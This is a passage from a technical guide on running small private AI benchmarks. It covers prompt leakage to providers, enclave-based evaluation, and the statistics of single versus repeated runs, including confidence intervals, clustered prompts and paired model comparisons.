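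Secrecy also won't stop a benchmark from becoming too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that private ones lost their ability to separate the best models much as public ones did. Only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence, but it's what one would expect if models are really improving.

### Every run sends the prompts to the provider

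A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the tester has to send the provider every prompt as readable text. If the provider keeps the prompts and trains on them, its next model gets an advantage in later comparisons with models from companies that didn't. The model being tested isn't affected, because its training ended before the prompts arrived. The prompts don't include the answers, but a tester who corrects the model in the chat, or asks a hosted model to grade against an answer key, sends those as well.

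The providers' terms offer some protection, especially for paid use through an API, the interface that lets programs send prompts to a model. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API, but it logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer in some circumstances. Its API service for running evaluations keeps stored data until the customer deletes it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing a request, but customers need approval. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a limit of 30 days for API data, with exceptions such as enforcing its usage policy.

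Testers need to take more care with consumer and free services. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a setting that lets the company use people's chats to improve Claude, so testers should check that it's off. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google could use unpaid prompts, but not paid ones, to improve its products, and human reviewers could read the unpaid ones. Spending a few dollars on API access may therefore protect a prompt set better than being discreet elsewhere.

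A tester can't check whether a provider keeps these promises, and the provider could break them by accident. Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, because a tester with suitable hardware can run them without sending the prompts to anyone.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, propose a way to do something similar with closed models. It relies on a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. The procedure works roughly like this:

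1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The tester and the model's owner each check the fingerprint, to make sure that the software won't pass their data to anyone.
3. The tester sends in the prompts and the owner sends in the model, both encrypted.
4. Each side approves the code that will run, and may hide parts of its own code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list.
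5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

In a pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered safety prompts that no model had ever processed. The evaluators still had to trust the chip maker. They also had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require, because Google's own services verified the signed fingerprint and they couldn't inspect some of Google's code, which was proprietary. Legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, according to Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, so a hobbyist with 20 prompts can't use the method yet.

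A cheaper option is to replace the prompts before a leak can matter. The tester writes a program that generates prompts from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same prompts, and a new seed produces new ones of the same kind. When a model comes out, the tester picks a new seed, keeps it private, and runs both the new model and the older ones on the resulting prompts. Earlier runs have exposed only prompts that are no longer in use. However, the older models need another run each time, and providers may have withdrawn some of them.

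Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the generator. Anyone can then make fresh questions, so memorising old ones doesn't help a model. But developers can also use a published generator to make unlimited practice questions, and the results of Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that such practice would raise scores on fresh questions too. A private tester would probably do better to keep both the generator and the seed secret.

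### What secrecy costs, and what a tester can still publish

Keeping the prompts secret prevents other people from finding mistakes in them. Narayanan and Kapoor found the flaw in the prime-number test of GPT-4 because they could see the numbers it used. Readers of a private test's results also can't check the grading or the number of attempts, so they have to trust that the tester didn't report selectively.

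In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues add that whoever runs a private benchmark may have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, for example, runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to AI developers. They propose keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, which includes an account of what the benchmark should measure and evidence that it does. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publisher keeps live questions confidential but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

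Truong and colleagues count the grading rule as benchmark content and would keep it private, because developers can tune a model to a known rule. For a small personal benchmark, publishing an outline of the rule seems worth the risk. An outline such as "A program runs the code and compares the output with a stored result" gives developers almost nothing to tune for, and readers can see from it that the tester's taste played no part. A detailed rubric is riskier to publish, because a line about a recognisable beak would reveal much of the prompt.

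A tester can also publish a hash of the prompts to prove later that they never changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. The tester puts the prompts, the answer key and the full grading rule in one file and posts its hash with the date before the next model comes out. When the tester retires the prompts and publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it.

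A hash doesn't show that the prompts are good or that the tester posted only one hash. A tester could post hashes of ten prompt sets and later reveal only the set that gave the most striking result. Numbering the sets publicly and reporting on all of them would help prevent this.

The number of attempts is harder to prove. The tester can post a hash of all the raw answers on the day of the run, which prevents later editing, but they could have discarded an earlier run first. Having a second person hold the prompts and run the benchmark would be better evidence. Professional evaluators often report too little as well. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and only 13 per cent fully described the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. Their disclosure form asks for all of these and for the status of each type of contamination, and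 it accepts "unknown" as an answer. For a prompt set that has already been through several hosted models, "unknown" is often the honest answer for direct contamination.

Raw answers should stay private for as long as the prompts do. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used questions from a restricted benchmark and stored only a hash of each one, but a check before release found 5,669 matches with fragments of the questions in 198 files, because the model had restated the questions in its reasoning.

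## How precisely one run measures a single model

Suppose a model passes a prompt on its only attempt, and the tester knows nothing else about the model or the prompt. The tester could represent that ignorance with a uniform prior, which treats every success probability p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The model passes with probability p, so the density after a pass is 2p, with a mean of 2/3. The chance that p lies below some value x is x², so the middle 95 per cent of the distribution runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99. A single pass makes it unlikely that the model almost never solves the prompt, but it rules out little else.

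Suppose the model gets one attempt at each of 20 prompts and passes 12, a score of 60 per cent. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates, depends on what the tester wants to estimate. If the 20 prompts stand for a wider population of similar prompts, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. If the tester cares only about these 20, it can be much smaller. For example, if the model always solves eight of them, never solves four, and solves the other eight half the time, the standard error is about 7 points.

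The 11 comes from drawing each prompt at random from the population and attempting it once. The model passes with probability 0.6, whatever mix of easy and hard prompts produces that average, so the variance of one result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging 20 independent results divides the variance by 20, and √(0.24/20) is 0.11. For the 7, the prompts stay fixed. Twelve of them give the same result every time. The other eight each pass half the time, with a variance of 0.25, so the total number of passes has a variance of 2. That number is typically about 1.4 away from 12, and 1.4/20 is 0.07.

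The larger figure also includes variation from the choice of prompts. Another tester who collected 20 prompts of the same kind might pick ten that the model always solves, or only six.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "data noise" for the chance variation in scores that comes from which questions are chosen, and "prediction noise" for the variation that comes from which answers the model happens to give. Only prediction noise matters when the goal is to measure performance on those particular questions, as in a driving theory test with published questions or an attempt on a famous open problem.

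### Splitting the variance

The usual derivation comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the same work, calls this population the "question universe". Write $b$ for the variance of the success probability from prompt to prompt, and $w$ for the variance of a single attempt, averaged over prompts:

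$$b = \operatorname{Var}(p_i), \qquad w = \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)].$$

If a tester runs $n$ independent prompts $k$ times each and averages everything into a score $S$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\left(b + \frac{w}{k}\right).$$

The $b$ term is the variation from sampling prompts, and the $w$ term is the variation between runs. Adding runs shrinks only the $w$ term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

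With one run, the formula simplifies. If $\mu$ is the average success probability, then $b = \mathbb{E}[p_i^2] - \mu^2$ and $w = \mu - \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$, which add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. A tester can therefore calculate the 11 points from the score alone, without knowing which prompts the model solves reliably. In the example, $b$ is 0.14 and $w$ is 0.10, so their sum is 0.24.

Miller's example assumes that success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then b is 1/12 and w is 1/6, so two thirds of a single run's variance comes from the randomness of the answers. With k runs, the variance falls to (1 + 2/k)/3 of its single-run value. Two runs remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and more runs can never remove more than two thirds. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only 18 per cent with two runs, 29 per cent with four and 42 per cent at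 the limit.

All this assumes that the prompts are a random sample, which a hand-picked private set is not. The 11 points describe how much scores would vary if the tester kept picking prompts in the same way. They don't account for the possibility that those prompts differ from the work the tester wants to predict performance on.

### A hundred attempts to spend

A tester limited to 100 attempts at prompts like Miller's could write 100 prompts and run each once, write 20 and run each five times, or choose something in between.

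| Prompts | Runs | Error from the choice of prompts | Error from the randomness of answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 10.0 |

The fourth column never changes because run-to-run variation depends only on the total number of attempts, n × k. Spreading those attempts over more prompts reduces the error in the third column. (The squares of the two errors add, so errors of 2.9 and 4.1 give a total error of 5.0.) This advantage holds for any mixture of difficulties, provided that the success probabilities differ and that a new prompt requires no more resources than another attempt. It is the main statistical argument for running each prompt once.

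The argument doesn't apply to someone who cares only about a particular set of prompts. For them, the third column is irrelevant and extra runs are fully worthwhile. In the example of 20 prompts and a score of 12, five runs would cut the standard error from 7 points to about 3 for those exact prompts, but only from 11 to 9 for the wider population of prompts.

### Five runs each for 16 models

How much repetition helps in practice depends on the ratio of w to b, which takes repeated runs to measure. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 16 models on the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They asked each model for a Python solution to each problem five times under each of two prompt templates, one detailed and one minimal. LeetCode's judge tested the programs, and only full acceptance counted as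 a pass. The temperature was 0.3 for nearly all the models. They dropped one problem because a model returned nothing for it, which left 99 problems and 15,840 graded answers.

On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 per cent of problems. This somewhat overstates how consistent the results are, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing a problem would pass it five times in a row 59 per cent of the time. Even so, few problems had a pass probability near 50 per cent, so there was little random variation for repeated runs to average out.

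Unlimited runs would remove w from the formula and leave b, so they can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + w/b. Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling and report a median of 1.34, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. For the median model, unlimited runs would therefore make a confidence interval at most 14 per cent narrower. The maximum narrowing was 2 per cent for Qwen-Turbo, the steadiest model, and 23 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, the most variable. With the minimal template, the median ceiling was almost the same, at 1.29.

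GPT-4.1 scored 59.6 per cent with the detailed template, close to the 60 per cent in the earlier example. Its b was 0.188 and its w was 0.055. With these values, one run through the 99 problems estimates the model's score on the wider population of problems with a standard error of 5.0 points. Averaging infinitely many runs would lower this to 4.4 points. One run estimates the model's score on those 99 problems alone with a standard error of only 2.3 points.

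Treating every answer from repeated runs as an independent result can make the error bar too narrow or too wide, depending on what it is meant to measure. Five runs of 99 problems produce 495 answers, and treating those as independent gives GPT-4.1 an interval 8.6 points wide. The interval should be about 18 points wide for the wider population of problems and about 4 for the fixed set. Across the models, the naive interval was typically half as wide as it should be for the wider population and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

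These results also change what we can infer about a prompt from one attempt. Under a uniform prior, a pass raised the estimate of p to 2/3. But if a model solves most prompts either always or never, one attempt is usually enough to show which kind a prompt is. In general, the expected success probability is μ + b/μ after one pass and w/(1 − μ) after one failure. For GPT-4.1 on these problems, those values are 0.91 and 0.13. If someone reran all the problems GPT-4.1 had failed once, its expected score would therefore be 13 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent calculated earlier for an even spread.

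The study covers one kind of task at one temperature, 0.3, which Zhou and colleagues note is lower than most repeated-sampling work uses. More randomness in the answers would probably raise the ceiling, as would more problems of medium difficulty. They tested only single answers, not agents, which take many steps and have more chances to diverge.

### When new prompts are expensive

For a private set, a new prompt usually costs far more than another attempt. The tester has to think of it, work out the answer and check that the grading works. Let a prompt cost $c_p$ and an attempt $c_a$. Then n prompts with k runs cost $n(c_p + kc_a)$, and for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

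$$\left(b+\frac{w}{k}\right)(c_p+kc_a) = bc_p + wc_a + k\,bc_a + \frac{wc_p}{k}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{w\,c_p}{b\,c_a}}.$$

Zhou and colleagues use 0.28 for w/b, which makes five runs best when a prompt costs as much as 88 attempts. Putting k = 1 and k = 2 into the expression above shows that a second run is worthwhile only when a prompt costs more than about seven attempts. Zhou and colleagues put this threshold at about 3.5 attempts, where k* reaches 1, but that is too low because the number of runs must be whole.

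Suppose a tester needs 30 minutes to write and check a prompt, and one minute to run and grade an attempt. The ratio is 30, so k* is 2.9 and three runs look best. However, this counts all the writing time against a single model. If the tester uses the same set on 20 models, each prompt still takes 30 minutes to write and check, but running it one more time on every model takes 20 minutes. The ratio falls to 1.5, and one run is best. Single runs therefore suit a fixed set that lasts for years better than a set written for a single occasion.

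The calculation applies while the tester is still designing the set. After that, adding prompts would break the comparison with models tested without them, so extra runs may be the only way to gain precision. Choosing the wrong number of runs does little harm. In Zhou and colleagues' calculations, using five runs when 16 would be best makes the interval 1.3 per cent wider than necessary, and using five when the best number is about 1.6 makes it 9 per cent wider.

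### What one run can't estimate

Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating a test like theirs to measure b and w separately, though there is little reason to repeat it for precision. One run can't separate b and w, because a passed prompt is recorded as 1 whether its p is 1 or 0.5. The score gives the sum b + w, which is enough to calculate the standard error for the wider population, but the standard error for the fixed set requires knowing w separately. After one run, a tester can say only that the fixed-set error is no larger than the wider-population error, so it is at most 11 points in the example.

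A second run is enough to estimate w roughly. Two attempts at the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of prompts whose result changes is an unbiased estimate of w. In the example, the eight uncertain prompts would produce about four disagreements in 20. Half of 4/20 is 0.10, and √(0.10/20) is about 0.07, the same 7 points as before. The tester needs to repeat the run on only a few models to learn roughly how repeatable the prompt set is.

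With so few prompts, this is only a rough guide. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the ceiling on the other half. The estimates were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, which is large when the typical ceiling is only 0.34 above 1.

### Tests where repetition buys more

Smaller models at a higher temperature can benefit much more from repetition. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) had four open models answer each question in four public benchmarks 50 times at temperature 0.7. On the MuSR story puzzles, the standard error for the small Qwen 2.5 7B was 1.82 points with one answer per question and 0.98 with 50. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, it fell only from 0.44 to 0.40. These figures are converted from the published ones to put them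 in the same terms.

| Test | Share of one run's variance due to the choice of prompts | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| The example with 20 prompts | 58% | 24% |
| Miller's even spread | 33% | 42% |
| Zhou and colleagues, median model | 74% | 14% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 23% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B on MuSR | about 28% | about 47% |
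| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro | about 84% | about 8% |

Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, measured how much several small models gained on MMLU-Pro by reasoning before they answered, and found shares from about 0 to 90 per cent. The 14 per cent from the LeetCode problems is therefore not a general rule. Even so, if new prompts are free, extra runs on the same prompts never give a more precise result than the same number of attempts at new ones.

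Zhang and colleagues report some differences between runs that are too large to explain by independent variation in each answer. Such variation should put the best and worst of 50 runs about 3 points apart, but Llama 3.1 8B's were 18.6 points apart on 1,319 school maths problems. Qwen's differed by 2.3 points. Something probably affected entire Llama runs rather than individual answers. The formulas above don't account for this, and it can't be detected from a single run.

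Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make one run more precise. If the success probabilities are spread evenly, as in his example, and each question needs a one-word true-or-false answer, temperature zero turns every p above one half into 1 and every p below it into 0. The run-to-run part of the variance vanishes, but b triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same. A single run is no more precise, and repeating it no longer helps. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, which rises from 67 to 75 per cent if the success probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Wang saw the same shift in the main source of noise when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Most of the noise came from the answers at temperature 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, with a similar total.

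Benchmark size affects how stable a score looks. *Jais 3* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of Arabic-language models ran each model three times on every Arabic benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90 per cent of the results varied by less than a point between runs. Scores on the least stable benchmark, which had 100 questions about long documents, typically varied by 3.1 points. Scores on the large benchmarks, including one with about 14,000 questions, typically varied by 0.2 points or less.

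These figures fit the formula. If w is 0.1, scores should vary between runs by 3.2 points with 100 questions and by 0.3 points with 14,000. Size isn't the only influence, though. Scores on a set of 180 questions about Arab culture varied by 1.3 points, while the same w would give 2.4. None of these figures include prompt-sampling variation. Even if a model scored 70 per cent on the same 100 questions three times in a row, the standard error for the wider population of questions would still be 4.6 points.

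Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests and repeats most of the smaller ones. The firm runs the five tests with 40 to 132 questions three or five times each. It runs the three tests with 657 to 3,000 questions once, as it does a set of 91 long office tasks. The repeats bring each of the five smaller tests to between 198 and 500 attempts, so their run-to-run error can't exceed about 3.6 points. But repeats don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of problems. For the test with 40 science problems, that error alone would be 4.6 points if success probabilities were evenly spread.

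### Related prompts count as fewer

Dividing the variance by n assumes that the prompts are independent. Five questions about the same document are not, since a model that misreads the document may fail all five. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups, then the variance of the score grows by a factor of

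$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If the 20 prompts are four documents with five questions each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3. The set is then equivalent to about seven independent prompts, and the standard error rises from 11 points to 19. The same formula covers repeated attempts at one prompt, which are the extreme case of related prompts. In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, so running 20 prompts five times has a design effect of 2.33. The 100 attempts are equivalent to 43 independent ones, and the standard error is 7.6 points, as before.

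The size of ρ has to be measured from data. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for groups of questions. The grouped standard error was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10 per cent larger on RACE-H, which also asks several questions per passage.

Variants of a single template are especially similar. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used a set of school maths problems with many versions of each template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals that ignored the grouping were equally wide for both designs, so with ten templates a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true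 score only 51 per cent of the time. Programming tasks from the same software project have less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects measured performance about as precisely as 26 chosen at random.

You can't estimate the size of this error from a test with very few groups. The standard method is to resample whole groups and see how much the score changes. When Qiu tried this on the programming tasks, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true score 53 per cent of the time with two projects, and never with one, because there was nothing to resample. Someone who generates 20 variants of one puzzle also has only one group, so no analysis of the scores will show how the model does on other puzzles.

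If a tester writes five prompts in each of four subjects and wants to know about exactly those four in equal parts, the subjects don't count as groups, unlike sets of variants, because another set of prompts would have the same mix of subjects. Qiu checked this on 500 competition maths problems. When the mix of topics and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, the scores were much less stable and ordinary intervals were too narrow. With a fixed mix, those intervals contained the true score 99 per cent of the time.

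### Intervals for small sets

The usual 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small to rely on the theorem. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which adjusts the normal formula for proportions, or an interval from a uniform prior. After S passes in N prompts, the uniform prior becomes the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). For one prompt, passed, this is the density 2p from the beginning. The table compares the three methods for 20 prompts.

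| Passes out of 20 | Normal | Wilson | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 39–81% | 39–78% | 38–78% |
| 19 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 76–99% |
| 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |

At 12 passes out of 20, the choice of interval method hardly matters. At 19, the normal interval extends past 100 per cent. At 20, it has zero width, even though a perfect score on 20 prompts doesn't prove that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in intervals for a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

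They also simulated tests of models with known success probabilities, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The nominal 95 per cent normal intervals contained the true value 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. This is partly because a score of zero or full marks produces an interval with no width. With an even spread, every score from 0 to 20 is equally likely on a 20-prompt test, so this happens in nearly one test in ten. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals contained the true value close to 95 per cent of the time at every test size.

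Miller recommends the normal formula for evaluations with many questions, where all three methods agree. In tests by Bowyer and colleagues, the uniform prior generally did at least as well as the normal formula even when the true success rates were mostly high or mostly low. That matters because few testers think a new flagship model is as likely to score 5 per cent as 85. The Wilson interval needs no prior and gives nearly the same answer as the uniform prior.

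Both recommended intervals treat the prompts as independent draws from a wider population, so they are too narrow if the prompts are related. They are too wide for someone who cares only about the 20 prompts in the set, and a second run would show roughly by how much.

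## How reliably one run each ranks two models

Suppose model A solves a prompt 70 per cent of the time, model B solves it 50 per cent of the time, and a tester gives each model one attempt. The probability that A passes and B fails is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the probability that B passes and A fails is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. They tie the other half of the time. The better model therefore wins only about a third of the time, although the worse one seldom wins.

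With 50 independent prompts like this, A leads by 10 on average. The difference on one prompt is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.2² = 0.46, so the lead over 50 prompts has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.46), or 4.8 prompts. A ties or trails B only about 2 per cent of the time. The table gives this probability for other gaps and numbers of prompts, with B always at 50 per cent.

| A's success probability | 1 prompt | 20 prompts | 50 prompts | 200 prompts |
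|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 72% | 44% | 34% | 17% |
| 60% | 70% | 32% | 18% | 2% |
| 70% | 65% | 12% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 55% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A 40-point gap gives a nearly safe ranking with 20 prompts. Successive generations of a model can differ by that much. On Davis's image prompts, ChatGPT went from 6 passes out of 17 to 13 in eight months. A 5-point gap, which could easily separate two rival models released in the same month, leaves the ranking doubtful even with 200 prompts. Halving the gap requires about four times as many prompts for the same reliability, which is why 60 per cent with 200 prompts matches 70 per cent with 50 prompts.

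### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Wang gives the example of two models that take different exams. If A scores 50 per cent on this year's exam and B scores 60 per cent on last year's, B may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. If both take the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same 10 points are stronger evidence that B is better.

With a fixed prompt set, every model takes the same exam. A tester who keeps the result for each prompt, and not just the totals, can make a paired comparison by subtracting B's result from A's on each prompt and analysing the differences. The variance of a difference is

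$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is large when the two models tend to pass and fail the same prompts. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it needs no new data. The covariance was zero in the opening example because every prompt was equally hard. Real prompts vary in difficulty, and mostly the same ones are hard for different models, so the table somewhat understates how reliably one run each ranks two models.

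For a small set, the simplest paired comparison is the sign test. It leaves out the prompts that both models pass or both fail, and checks whether the others split too unevenly to be chance. Suppose that on 20 prompts A alone solves five, B alone solves one, and they tie on the other 14. If the models are equally good, the six disagreements are like six coin tosses, and A wins at least five of them with probability 7/64, or 0.11. The usual two-sided test also counts the equally likely case in which B wins at least five, which doubles the probability to 0.22.

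A leads by 20 percentage points here, but if the two models were equally good, there would still be a 22 per cent chance of their six disagreements splitting 5–1 or more unevenly. Only a 6–0 split would fall below the conventional 5 per cent threshold. To get below it when B wins one prompt, A needs to win eight, and when B wins two, A needs ten.

If the tester considered every chance of A winning a disagreement, from 0 to 1, equally plausible before the run, then after a 5–1 split the probability that A is the better model is 94 per cent. That leaves a 6 per cent probability that B is better, which is a different quantity from the 0.22. The 94 per cent is probably too high for two models already known to be close, but it is still reason enough to pick A if the choice has to be made today, though not to announce that A is better without more evidence.

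With so few disagreements, the tester should use the exact coin-toss calculation. Wang shows that the sign test, the ordinary standard error and resampling of the prompts all give nearly the same answer on large sets, where they depend on

$$z = \frac{W_A - W_B}{\sqrt{W_A + W_B}},$$

with $W_A$ and $W_B$ the numbers of prompts that only A and only B solve. For the 5–1 split, z is 1.63, and the normal approximation gives 0.10, less than half the exact figure. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a free Python library for comparisons like this, which offers an exact version of the test for fewer than 25 disagreements. That covers any set of 20 prompts.

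A very hard prompt that only A solved shouldn't get extra weight, because B might have solved it on another run. Wang found that when the best model usually solved a question, much worse models also solved it occasionally in 1,000 attempts. Wang would accept a sample of one for a problem that nobody could solve by luck, such as an open problem with a checkable proof.

### How big a gap one run each can detect

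Wang made paired comparisons between all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of graded answers. The standard error of the difference between two models usually turned out to be about the same as the standard error of one model's score,

$$\operatorname{SE}(A-B) \approx \operatorname{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where p is A's accuracy and N is the number of prompts. For 20 prompts and a score of 60 per cent, this gives the familiar 11 points. If the two models had answered different prompts, it would be about 15.

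The two errors match because of how difficulty is distributed. In the statistical model that fits Wang's data, most prompts are either very easy or very hard, and two similar models have the same success probability on each prompt. Half of the variance of one model's score then comes from the choice of prompts and half from the randomness of its answers. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the half that comes from the prompts. The two models' answers vary independently, so the halves that come from randomness add up to the variance of one score.

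A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5 per cent level. By Wang's rule, this requires a difference of 21 points with 20 prompts, 14 with 50 and 10 with 100. For fewer than about 100 prompts, these figures are a guide for planning, and the tester should still use the sign test on the actual results.

Wang also works out the figures for HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them.

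| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The third row of the table covers running a fixed set once per model. On this benchmark, a single paired run ranks two models about as reliably as the average of many unpaired runs.

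Wang found more noise than the rule predicts on multiple-choice tests where models score close to random guessing. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six small models that scored between 24 and 29 per cent on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. The standard error was about 1.15 points for one model's score and 1.28 for a paired difference, so the rule was off by about a tenth, perhaps because these models were guessing on many questions. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not apply to drawings or essays marked on a scale.

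### Why repetition helps a comparison more than a score

In the HumanEval table, averaging many runs cuts the error of a paired comparison by half or more. In the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues, unlimited runs could narrow the interval for a typical model's score by only 14 per cent. These findings are compatible because most of the error in one model's score came from the choice of prompts, and comparing two models on the same prompts removes much of that error.

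With $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ for the two models' success probabilities on prompt i, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ for their average single-attempt variances, the variance of the difference after k runs each is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i}) + \frac{w_A+w_B}{k}\right).$$

If both models' success probabilities have variance b across prompts and correlation r with each other, the first term is 2b(1 − r). It is smaller when the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. (Miller's worked example uses r = 0.5 and gives the reduction as a third, but his formula gives a half.) The correlation doesn't affect the second term, so as r rises, random variation in the answers makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

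For the median model in the LeetCode study, w was about 0.34 times b. If two such models have a correlation of 0.8, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval for their difference by 39 per cent, and if the correlation is 0.9, by 52 per cent. The correlations are illustrative, but the calculation shows how repetition can look nearly useless for scoring one model and valuable for comparing two, even with the same data.

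Wang also found that run-to-run variation usually exceeded prompt-sampling variation in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the run-to-run standard error was typically about twice the prompt-sampling standard error, so run-to-run variation made up about 80 per cent of the total variance. It was about six times as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. At low temperatures, prompt-sampling variation can be the larger of the two, as it was on CRUXEval.

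### Rankings that changed when researchers repeated them

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on six tasks, 30 times each. They also ran ten reasoning strategies, such as drafting several solutions and choosing between them, with a single model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best systems' scores overlapped from run to run. The top model beat its nearest rival in 88 per cent of head-to-head runs, and the top strategy beat its own in 77 per cent. A tester who ran the top two strategies once each would have failed to put the better one ahead nearly a quarter of the time.

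If scores vary roughly normally, averaging two runs of each model would raise the 88 per cent to about 95. The strategies would need five runs each to reach that level. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't have helped, since the strategies that Potatmitis and colleagues tested at zero still varied about as much from run to run.

The ranking was clearer where the gap between models was larger. Across the six tasks, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.76 and DeepSeek V3.2, in second place, averaged 0.65. Both 95 per cent intervals were about 0.02 wide, so the order of these two was not in doubt after 30 runs.

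Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, gave eight models 105 maths problems, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each test three times and compared the ranking from each single run with the ranking by majority vote over all three. In 10 of 12 comparisons, at least one pair of models swapped places.

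The observed 83 per cent rate of at least one swap is less serious than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and a swap in any pair counts. Three near-tied pairs, each with a 45 per cent chance of swapping, would produce the same rate. The leaders, Grok-4 and o3-mini, scored 79.7 and 77.5 per cent overall and were statistically indistinguishable, while Claude Opus 4 was well behind at 63.8. Using three runs instead of one did not change any judgement about whether two models differed significantly.

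Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also report that averaging two runs removed about 83 per cent of the swaps, while going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only about 5 per cent. The 83 per cent figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because the reference was a three-run ranking that included the same two runs. Still, a small gain in precision can plausibly fix many swaps if the swapped models were nearly tied.

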